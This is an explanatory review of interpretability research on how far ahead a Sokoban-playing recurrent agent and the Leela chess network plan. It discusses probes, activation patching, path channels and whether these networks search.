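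The results differ so much because the labels require different things of the probe. A probe for a single square needs only the arrow on that square. Finding the agent's seventh action from now takes more steps, even if the activations contain a correct arrow for every square on the agent's route. One has to start at the agent's square, follow the arrow to the next square, read the arrow there, and continue until the seventh. A linear probe can't do this because it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while the square that matters for the seventh action changes from board to board. There are also routes for several boxes on the board at once, and Bush and colleagues point out that it is usually unclear which of them the agent will follow first.

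The whole-layer probes could therefore find the route but not follow it, and the connected arrows give a better estimate of how many steps ahead the network encodes.

### What the 50-step figure counts

To measure the planning horizon in actions, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe for box pushes and grouped the pushes by how many actions later they happened. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of the pushes that were 50 actions away.

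This figure is the share of actual pushes that the probe got right, so it doesn't change if the probe predicts a push from a square that no box ever leaves. The probe's F1 score over all distances, which does penalise such false alarms, was 86.4%.

The choice of episodes matters more. An episode shorter than 50 actions can't contain a push 50 actions ahead. Half of the ordinary training levels have solutions of 30 actions or fewer, so most ordinary levels would contribute nothing to the 50-step figure. Taufeeque and colleagues used Boxoban's hard levels, which earlier DRC agents had failed to solve. They stopped each episode after 120 actions and left out the first five because the plan was still forming. Only the first 70 actions of an episode could therefore have a push 50 actions ahead of them, and only if the episode lasted long enough. The 50-step figure thus describes long episodes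 in which the plan has already formed.

The label also excludes some pushes, because it covers only the *next* push from each square. If one box will leave a square in 10 actions and another will leave it in 50, the later push is not tested. Every push that counts towards the 50-step figure is therefore from a square that no other box leaves in the meantime. These are probably the easier cases, since the network has only one future push to store for that square.

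A probe can also infer part of the answer from the level's layout. A box in a narrow corridor can only move along it, and a box against a wall cannot move away from the wall, so the probe often has fewer than four directions to choose from. Bush and colleagues' raw-board probes, given the contents of a 3 × 3 block of squares, reached F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.42 for the four push directions, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for probes given the second layer's activations for the same block. Local layout therefore explains only part of the success, at least on average over all distances. Testing a raw-board probe only on pushes 50 actions away would show how much layout helps at that distance, but this comparison is missing.

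Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a weaker player, a ResNet with no memory from one step to the next, and probed it in the same way on medium-difficulty levels. It solved only about 60% of the levels, yet the probe predicted pushes 50 actions ahead with 80% accuracy. Taufeeque and colleagues believe that the ResNet also forms long plans. Another possible explanation is that many distant pushes are easy to predict once a network has matched each box to a target. Both explanations could be true, but the second would mean that a plan of 50 actions contains few difficult choices.

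The probe might also have memorised the levels, since Taufeeque and colleagues describe their validation data as 20% of the time steps, not 20% of the levels. This is unlikely to have made much difference, because the probe has fewer than a thousand weights and applies the same ones to every square of every board, so it could hardly store the solutions to thousands of levels. The evidence supports an encoded horizon of at least about 50 actions on hard levels that take a long time to finish.

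### Forcing the agent to take another route

To find out whether the agent uses the routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent had to walk to the part of the board that contained the boxes. In the other, three boxes were already next to targets, and the agent had to push a fourth along one of the two routes. The agent normally took the short route. Bush and colleagues drew 25 levels for each set and rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, or 200 levels per set.

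For each possible answer k, such as "left" or "never", the probe has a list of weights wₖ. Adding wₖ to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer there. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

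| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route (%) | Same, random weights (%) | Box takes the long route (%) | Same, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly from one random set to another. This suggests that almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes send the agent the other way. The trained weights did much better at every layer, except that for boxes at the first layer the gap was only 25 points. When the edit didn't mark the short route as "never", the success rate fell, much further for the agent's route than for the box's.

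Taufeeque and colleagues wanted an edit that would work on ordinary hard levels. Bush and colleagues' main method adds the same amount whatever the activations already contain, so it can change too little in one position and too much in another. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen value α. If h is the list of activations at a square and p is the probe's list of weights for that direction, the score is h · p. The new activations h′ should be as close as possible to h while giving a score of at least α. The solution is

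h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights. Moving the activations in the direction of p raises the score fastest, so it requires the smallest change. Adding p once raises the score by ‖p‖², and dividing the shortfall α − h · p by this amount shows how many copies of p to add. If the score is already high enough, the activations stay as they are. For example, if h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 28, the score is 3, the shortfall is 25 and ‖p‖² is 25. The edit therefore adds one copy of p, giving (4, 4), which has a score of 28. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

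On hard levels, the box-direction edit produced the intended move in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits called for moves that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when it later had to come away from it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions for each box, and in 82.5% of cases at least one worked without an obvious deadlock. Because the 49.3% figure includes edits that contradict the rest of the plan, it understates how much the agent relies on the representation. Allowing three attempts per box makes 82.5% an overestimate of how reliably one can steer the agent.

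The results for the agent's own movements were very different. The agent-direction probe had an F1 score of 72.3%, but editing with it worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with the more generous measure. Anyone who relied on the F1 score alone would have overestimated how much this representation affects the next action.

Differences between the levels explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and Bush and colleagues' 98.8%. In their levels, the agent was walking towards the boxes with nothing to push. On hard levels, it is often about to push a box, and then the plan for the box largely determines where the agent goes. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simple levels. Their agent-direction edit could determine which of two equally good paths the agent took, but the box-direction edit worked better when there were many possible paths. The agent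 also abandoned a poor route they had forced on it as soon as they stopped editing.

None of these experiments shows a *used* horizon of 50 actions. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood, so they changed its next action, not one 50 actions later. Bush and colleagues edited squares further along the short route, but they repeated the edit at every step and changed the start of the long route. Their results therefore don't show how far ahead an edited square can be while still affecting the present move.

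Another of Bush and colleagues' experiments comes closer. In these levels, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box is at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent did this in all 200 levels. In one version of the edit, they changed only the activations at the entrance square, making them represent the agent stepping into the corridor. When they made this edit at the second layer, the agent usually moved the first box out of the way instead and solved the level. The represented future step changed an earlier push, but it was only a few actions ahead, so the lower bound on the used horizon is much smaller than the one on the encoded horizon.

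### The plan takes time to form

The corridor levels also show how the plan grows. The agent can solve most of them if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move. Bush and colleagues made versions of a similar set with corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long, and counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of each version. It needed zero, one, two and three steps respectively, so each additional step dealt with about four more squares of corridor. During these steps, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end, and the agent changed its first push once the route reached the entrance.

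On standard levels, the decoded plan becomes longer and more accurate during thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points, and that the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Thinking steps helped most on levels with long solutions. The agent needed 128 of them to solve one much larger level from another collection.

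The agent also takes time to think without being forced to. On some levels, it walks in a small circle without touching any boxes, even though each step of this *pacing* carries a 0.1-point penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the box-direction probe's F1 score was only 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without one. F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

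A plan might improve during a cycle just because time passes, so Taufeeque and colleagues also intervened on the agent's behavior. Making the agent take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these agents replaced much of their pacing with standing still. These results are strong evidence that most pacing gives the network time to compute, although some cycles may be accidental.

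A measurement at the first step underestimates the DRC's horizon, because the network has completed only three ticks and its plan may cover only part of the level. Five steps later, its plan can be much longer, even if it has not moved a box. Researchers who report a horizon for a recurrent network should therefore state how much computation preceded the measurement. The ResNet does not have this problem, because it computes its plan from scratch at every step and the plan doesn't improve as the episode goes on.

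### How the network builds a route

The probes showed where the routes were but not how the network constructed them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the network's weights. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store future movements, and called these *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will move right.

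Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues could edit these channels directly instead of using probes. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, the figure rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so the earlier agent-direction edit rarely worked partly because of the probe. The agent channels also matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included cases where it was.

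The network's first weights detect boxes and targets and start routes beside them by raising the numbers in the path channels on nearby squares. Small grids of weights called *kernels* then extend the routes, with one set working forwards from a box and another backwards from a target. Each application can extend a route by one square, and because the network has several layers, a route can grow by several squares per action. Other kernels add turns, but they have smaller weights, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

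Walls put negative numbers into the path channels, and these numbers stop routes from passing through the walls. The kernels that extend a route can also carry the negative numbers back along it, erasing a dead end square by square. In one example, a route growing backwards from a target went up at a junction, turned right and hit a wall. The negative numbers spread back and weakened the upward route, and another route then grew from the junction and joined the one from the box. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the dead end survived and the network planned a route through the wall.

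They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at places where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Making that number positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in those for imminent moves. This is good evidence that an obstacle represented further along a route can change an earlier part of the plan, but it does not measure how many actions ahead the effect reaches.

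If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the stronger one wins. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times in different directions, this could suppress a move the network needs. The network avoids this by representing moves up to about ten actions ahead in short-term channels and moves about ten to fifty actions ahead in long-term channels. The earlier move does not suppress the later one in the long-term channel, and once the first box has passed, the later move appears in the short-term channel.

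To test whether the agent needs the stored routes, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier computation, while letting the network recalculate them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. They also found path channels, extension kernels and suppression between directions in four other separately trained copies of the network. The mechanism therefore isn't unique to one training run, though it may be specific to this architecture and this game.

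### Zig-zag levels and the fading plan

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether a grid that builds its routes square by square can work on boards of any size. They used zig-zag levels, in which the agent must take boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is long but simple. The agent solved every level up to 15 × 15 squares, including the border, but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. In the larger levels it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

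Before running this test, they had to replace the final part of the network, which only accepts 10 × 10 boards, with simple probes that read the next action from the last layer. These probes matched the original on only 77.9% of actions in medium-difficulty levels, so they could have caused the failure. Later work suggests that the probes were not the cause. On very large boards, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues saw the numbers in the path channels fade as a route grew, until it could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and update the routes by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25, still using the same kind of probes. Multiplying by 1.4 could make the numbers chaotic on a 40 × 40 board and trap the route in a loop.

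A plan of 50 actions is compatible with a limit of 10 to 15 squares because fading limits the length of each route rather than the length of the whole plan. On a standard board, 50 actions can include pushes of several boxes and the walking between them. Each box may need to travel only a few squares, so the plan can consist of several short routes that don't fade.

The zig-zag result doesn't directly measure the horizon either. An agent can push a box along part of a route and plan the rest later, so solving a 15 × 15 level doesn't show that it had the whole route in its activations at the start. Failure at 16 × 16 does limit how long a solution the network can complete on this kind of level, but only with its original weights. The same route-building mechanism reached much further after a small change to those weights, so the failure reflects how strongly the network had learned to maintain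 a route on small boards.

### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues argue that the agent searches, largely because they saw its plans change. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its own way, and then switched to a longer route that worked. It also replanned when the researchers added a wall across its route mid-episode. The relation between corridor length and thinking steps fits this view well, because a longer search should take more time.

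In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues were not convinced that the network searches, because they found neither rival plans held at the same time nor a mechanism for comparing them. They could predict the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly from its activations, but they suspected that the probe was just counting the squares the agent would step on. The number of thinking steps a level required also didn't match the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This mismatch is weak evidence against search because, as they acknowledged, the network could be searching with a different heuristic.

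The 2025 study, by an overlapping group of researchers, provided much of what was missing. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the path channels at the first tick, and one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the connections that caused this suppression, both routes remained. The kernels also represent how a move changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. Negative numbers at walls make the network reject routes that cannot work. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that the strength of a route is a rough measure of its value.

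That measure is strange, however. In another test, they started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route, because that route had higher numbers when it reached the target. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. It normally chooses short routes only because they tend to connect first. Although its training penalised every step, the strength of a route does not reflect its length.

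The DRC clearly generates alternative routes, rejects some that fail and selects among the rest, but it does not reliably select the one with the best outcome. Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one reads Taufeeque and colleagues' requirement that a network select the plan with the highest value. "Search" seems a fair description of how the DRC finds a route for a single box, provided the word does not imply that it carefully compares how good the routes are.

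Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal reasoning is strong, but the evidence that the network evaluates complete solutions is weaker, because the mechanism they found chooses between routes for one box and does not explain how the network decides which box to move next. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway along its planned route, goes to another and then returns to the first, apparently to save walking. But in one simple level, it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

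## How far ahead does a chess network look, and do those future moves affect its choice?

Leela is simpler to test than the DRC in one respect, because it computes each move in a single forward pass and carries nothing over to the next. A measurement therefore doesn't depend on how long the network has been running. It also helps that Leela, a transformer like most language models, has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares rather than for each token. It scores a move using only the final activations at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would also store information about *future* moves at the squares those moves involve, and they designed their experiments around this guess.

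### Patching one square in one layer

Activation patching combines runs on a clean board, which is the puzzle itself, and a corrupted board, which differs from it by one small change. Each patch copies the 768 numbers for one square at one layer from a run on the corrupted board into a run on the clean board, and the remaining layers then run as usual. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the network's choice depended on information at that square and layer that differed between the two boards. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle has 960 possible patches.

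The choice of corrupted board determines what the experiment can detect. Removing the queen would change activations everywhere and reveal nothing specific about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues wanted changes that matter only because of what happens later in the line, and they used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million, to find them. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a board only if Leela's probability for the correct move fell below 10% while the weak network's evaluation of that move hardly worsened. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since a new, stronger move would then explain Leela's switch. Of the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the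 puzzle where White plays a knight to g6 and later mates with a rook on h4, the altered square is h6, on the file along which the rook gives mate.

(Leela normally receives the last eight positions, including the current one. Jenner and colleagues first retrained it slightly to do without them, because otherwise they would have had to invent a plausible history for every corrupted board.)

They measured each effect in log odds. If Leela gives a move probability p, its log odds are

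ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Patching the landing square of the third ply at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A move that starts at 50% therefore ends at −1.88, and converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or 13%. The fall in probability depends on the starting point. Lowering the log odds by 1.88 always divides the odds by about 6.6, which takes a move from 90% to 58%, but from 99% only to 94%. Log odds make these cases comparable.

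For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third plies. At layer 10, these maxima averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it picks the highest of 61 squares in each puzzle after the fact, while the experiment fixed the third-ply square in advance.

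The square where patching had the largest effect also changed from layer to layer. In early layers it was the altered square, because the two boards initially differ only there. In late layers it was the landing square of the first ply, where Leela reads off its move. Neither pattern is evidence of look-ahead. The third-ply square stood out only in the middle layers. In the example, this is consistent with Leela gathering information about h6 at h4 and then passing it to g6.

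Replacing the whole clean board with the corrupted one takes the correct move from at least 50% to below 10%. This lowers its log odds by at least 2.2 in every puzzle, and possibly by far more, so the average of 1.88 may not be most of the total effect. Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they appear at all, but that some puzzles show none even after all the filtering.

### From the third ply back to the first

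Leela has 24 attention heads in each layer, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information the first square receives from the second, so there are 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million in the network. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one for moving information from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first.

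They then ablated that weight, removing its contribution by setting it to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to cut its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. So L12H12 can carry information from the third ply back to the present choice, and in some puzzles the choice depends heavily on that information. In many other puzzles, zeroing the single weight had less effect, and Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also carry this information.

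A second group of heads seems to work in the opposite direction. These *piece-movement heads* link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, and Jenner and colleagues found 78 of them by inspecting their weights on example positions. If the third ply puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose best line continues beyond three plies and cut the flow of information out of the third-ply square in the heads for the piece that would land there. They kept the link to the square the piece comes from, so that Leela could still represent the move itself but not what follows from it. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, had little effect.

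This result suggests that Leela's choice depends on the consequences of the third ply, which lie slightly further ahead than the ply itself, but it does not show how much further Leela looks. Piece-movement heads probably also do simpler work, such as relaying which squares a piece attacks in the current position, and some of the damage could come from losing that.

### Reading the third ply with a probe

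The patching results show that the third-ply square matters but not that its activations identify the third ply. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a *bilinear* probe, which takes activations from two squares and scores how well they fit together. Let t₁ be the square where the first ply lands and t₃ the square where the third ply lands. The probe gives each square y the probability

p(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [ (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c ],

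where h_y is the list of 768 activations at square y and h_t₁ is the list at the first ply's landing square. U and V are learned matrices that shrink each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get each square's score. An attention head computes its weights in much the same way, and L12H12 gave Jenner and colleagues the idea for the design. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

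In the example, the first probe receives g6 and should choose h4. On puzzles outside its training set, the probe chose the right landing square 92% of the time from activations after layer 12. The same probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right 15% of the time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later repeated the measurement on a similar set of solved puzzles and got 90%.

The probe receives the correct first move, however, so it only has to predict where the next piece lands given that the knight goes to g6. A gain over a random network shows only that training made the third ply easier to read, as with the corridor photographs discussed earlier. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but would leave him worried about any claim about what the network does with the information.

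The obvious next step is to edit Leela's activations along the direction the probe has learned. Jenner said that subtracting this direction often makes Leela play badly, but that arbitrary changes to the activations can do as much damage. He also had no experiment in which adding a direction made Leela prepare for a different future move, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban when they sent the agent down the long route. The chess interventions only remove support for the correct move, and one has to infer from where they work and where they don't that they removed information about the future.

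### The fifth and seventh plies

Cruz applied the same methods to longer sequences of moves. He counts each turn by either side as one move (a ply), so his seventh move is Leela's fourth, counting the one it is about to make.

Jenner and colleagues had noticed that their effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. He numbers the squares in order of appearance. In a 112 puzzle, the first two plies land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. The knight sacrifice on g6 is an example, because Black captures the knight there. In a 123 puzzle, all three plies land on different squares.

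In five-ply lines, patching the fifth-ply square affected the first move much more in some of these patterns than in others. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the player gives up a piece, then a second one on another square, and then plays the decisive move on a third. It was moderate in 11234 puzzles. There was hardly any effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth ply captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz found the same ranking among three-ply puzzles. The third ply mattered most when it followed a capture on the square of the player's previous move, less when all the squares differed, and least when it captured the piece that had just moved.

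In puzzles where each later ply lands on a new square, the probe was less accurate for plies further ahead, and by the seventh ply it did only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Patching the seventh-ply square had a small effect in most groups of puzzles. Cruz suggests that seven plies is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

Head L12H12 followed a similar pattern. In 11223 puzzles it carried information directly from the fifth ply's square to the first's, and in a few groups of seven-ply puzzles it carried a little from the seventh. The same configuration of squares tended to activate the head whether the configuration occurred at plies one to three or three to five. Two groups of five-ply puzzles did not fit this account. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, played a similar role in lines that did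 not.

### Why three and seven are both defensible

The table puts the two studies together.

| Ply | Whose move | Reading its landing square with a probe | Patching its landing square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Opponent | High accuracy | Little separate effect |
| 3rd | Player | 92%, against 15% on a random network | Large on average (log odds fall by 1.88) |
| 4th | Opponent | Less accurate than for the 5th | Little separate effect |
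| 5th | Player | Less accurate than for the 3rd | From strong to almost none, depending on the squares |
| 7th | Player | Slightly better than on a random network | Small |

The network's horizon is three plies if the criterion is an accurate probe and a large average effect, and seven if it is the last ply with any detectable signal. Both answers are correct. They differ because the criteria differ, which is also why one accuracy curve earlier gave horizons of three, six and nine steps.

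Because the planning horizon is a maximum, the strong effect in the 11223 puzzles is enough to support a used horizon that reaches the fifth ply. The evidence for the seventh ply is weaker because the effect is small, which makes it harder to rule out that the square matters for another reason, such as being next to the enemy king.

Cruz tested no lines longer than seven plies, so seven is not an upper bound either. Several features of the seven-ply test could also have weakened the signal. He had about 2,200 seven-ply puzzles, a tenth as many as for the shorter lines, and to get that many he had to include puzzles that were easier for the weak network. He kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the first three plies a probability of at least 50%, but he did not check the later plies. If Leela's line had a different fifth or seventh ply from the one in the puzzle database, Cruz was looking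 for the planned move on the wrong square.

Seven plies also involve only four decisions by the network, its present move and three later ones. The opponent makes the other three moves, and often has only one sensible reply.

### What patching misses

Patching can miss information that the network holds, and the clearest example is the opponent's moves, the second and fourth plies. Cruz's probes could read where these moves land, yet patching those squares had little effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. Leela presumably has to take the second ply into account to prepare a mate on the third. Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The opponent's reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, so Leela may not need to store much about it. Or the patch may remove the opponent's best reply from consideration, which would not lower the log odds of a first move that is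 good despite that reply.

Patching one component at a time also misses information that several components share. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. Lin and colleagues approximated each layer with a large set of *features*, simple units of which only a few are active at once, and could match many of them to a chess concept. In one position, White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. They found three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that all carry information about the bishop to the h7 square. When they cut the link from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.8% to 23.4%. They report that removing any single feature of this kind has only a weak effect.

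When Lin and colleagues instead subtracted twice each feature's normal contribution, the probability fell to 0.7%. They take this as a sign that the same information is spread over many layers. But subtracting twice the contribution reverses the signal, so the features in effect indicate that the bishop does *not* cover h7. The drop therefore shows that the information matters, but not how much of it the three features supply. Some researchers patch several heads of a language model together because information can be spread out in this way.

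A third difficulty is that the rest of the network may compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for single attention heads. They calculated how much a head's output directly adds to the score of the correct next word, then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head directly adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. They found this *self-repair* in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes later components restored more than the ablation had removed, so the model did better without the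 head.

The word "repair" suggests that some backup switches on when a component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied language models judging whether statements are true, and varied the strength λ of the main signal behind the verdict, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). They found that the contribution E of a later component to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line,

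E(λ) = own + γλ,

where *own* is what the component contributes when the main signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component takes 0.5 off the correct verdict's lead in normal running and adds 0.5 once the main signal is gone. It was pushing against the signal all along, and the ablation removes both the signal and the push. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the main signal, 68 responded reliably to it, and 52 of those pushed against it.

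On either account, an ablation understates how much a component matters. None of these studies measured self-repair in Leela, so the size of the error there is unknown. Rushing and Nanda identified one cause of self-repair in language models, which rescale their activations before producing an output. When an ablation shrinks the activations, the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda think this may account for about 30% of self-repair, though Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5% in their experiments. Leela rescales its activations in every layer, so this cause could well apply there too. The log odds reductions in chess were measured after any such compensation, which could completely hide an effect as small as the one at the seventh ply.

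Compensation makes a horizon look shorter, but interventions can also make it look longer. Mixing activations from two boards puts the network in a state that no real position produces, and the network may play badly for that reason alone. The comparisons with other squares, other heads and the other 4,095 weights test for this, and they make it an unlikely explanation for the large effects at the third ply.

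### Hard, solved, single-line puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500, or 2.5%. Each of their three filters affects what one can conclude.

Jenner and colleagues first discarded any puzzle in which the weak network gave one of the player's moves a probability above 10%, which they say immediately made the results much cleaner. This also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, from 47% to 83%. The effects are generally much stronger in these same-square puzzles. In the others, zeroing the link from the third ply in L12H12 had even less effect than zeroing all the head's other weights. The averages for the third ply therefore largely reflect puzzles with sacrifices.

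The puzzle set also includes only puzzles in which Leela gives each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%. Without this filter, nobody would know which future move to look for. But it means the 92% figure applies only to puzzles in which Leela follows the correct line, so it doesn't measure how often Leela represents that line in hard puzzles generally. The filter also excludes puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but then answers wrongly.

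The last filter kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was obvious, as measured by the weak network. If there were two good replies, the third ply would depend on which one the opponent chose, so the probe would have no single correct move to predict. But positions with several good replies are also those in which a player would have to consider several lines, so the filter removes much of the evidence that could distinguish looking ahead along one line from searching over several.

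Even with the filters, the experiments show that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but they can't show how often it does. Jenner's impression is that these mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and he points out that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions that add up over a game. When Filan asked whether look-ahead is absent there, Jenner guessed that it always happens to some extent but has less influence when simpler rules are enough to choose a move. The experiments can't distinguish absent look-ahead from look-ahead with little influence, since an ablation should change little in either case.

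### Look-ahead or search?

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead, but they don't claim that it searches, which would involve comparing lines of play. A network could look ahead without searching if it followed one promising line, found a flaw in it and fell back on a safe move. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, and there is some evidence for this.

Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move leads to its own clear continuation, line A or line B. Only about 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Patching the square where the third ply of line B lands often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of line A, and the same held with the lines reversed. So Leela had information about the later moves of both lines at once, and each line's later moves supported its own first move. This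 doesn't show that Leela compares the lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so making B's first move less likely automatically makes A's more likely. Cruz also found that L12H12 handled the two lines separately, with little exchange between them.

Jenner described a more informative test to Filan. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating sequence, blocking one of them left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, while blocking both lowered the estimate by more than the two separate effects combined. A player who had found both mates would judge the position the same way. Jenner and colleagues never turned this into a full experiment.

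Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features in BT4 that most influence each of the two leading moves. They found that the two sets shared only 7% of their features on average, and under 2% when BT4 strongly preferred one move. They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. However, the overlap would also be low if BT4 recognised a separate pattern for each move, and the output design makes a low overlap more likely because Leela scores each move from its own two squares. Their better evidence for look-ahead comes from the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6. While BT4 computes the knight move, features for a rook attack become active at h4, and later features pass this information to g6. This is the same path that a different method found in another network.

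The main objection came from a critic who replied to Jenner and colleagues online and doubted that Leela looks ahead at all. The critic argued that Leela recognises multi-move patterns instead. In training, it would learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the rook. A network using this pattern would still need information about whether h4 is available, so damaging that information would hurt its play, and a probe might find h4 marked as important. The critic expects the difference to show in unfamiliar positions. If no training game had contained that bishop retreat, a network that relied on the pattern would still sacrifice the knight, whereas one that worked through the moves would find that the mate fails.

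Jenner answered that there is no sharp boundary between pattern matching and a general procedure. A network might learn the pattern for these exact squares, for any rook mate on the h-file, for any rook mate at all, or for any attack that a retreating piece could block, and each of these is closer to a general procedure than the last. He places Leela somewhere in the middle because the attention heads do the same work in a wide range of positions. Cruz's results add to this evidence, since L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares at different points in a line. There would be no reason to expect this if the network had learned only a collection of unrelated patterns. Still, Cruz says he cannot tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

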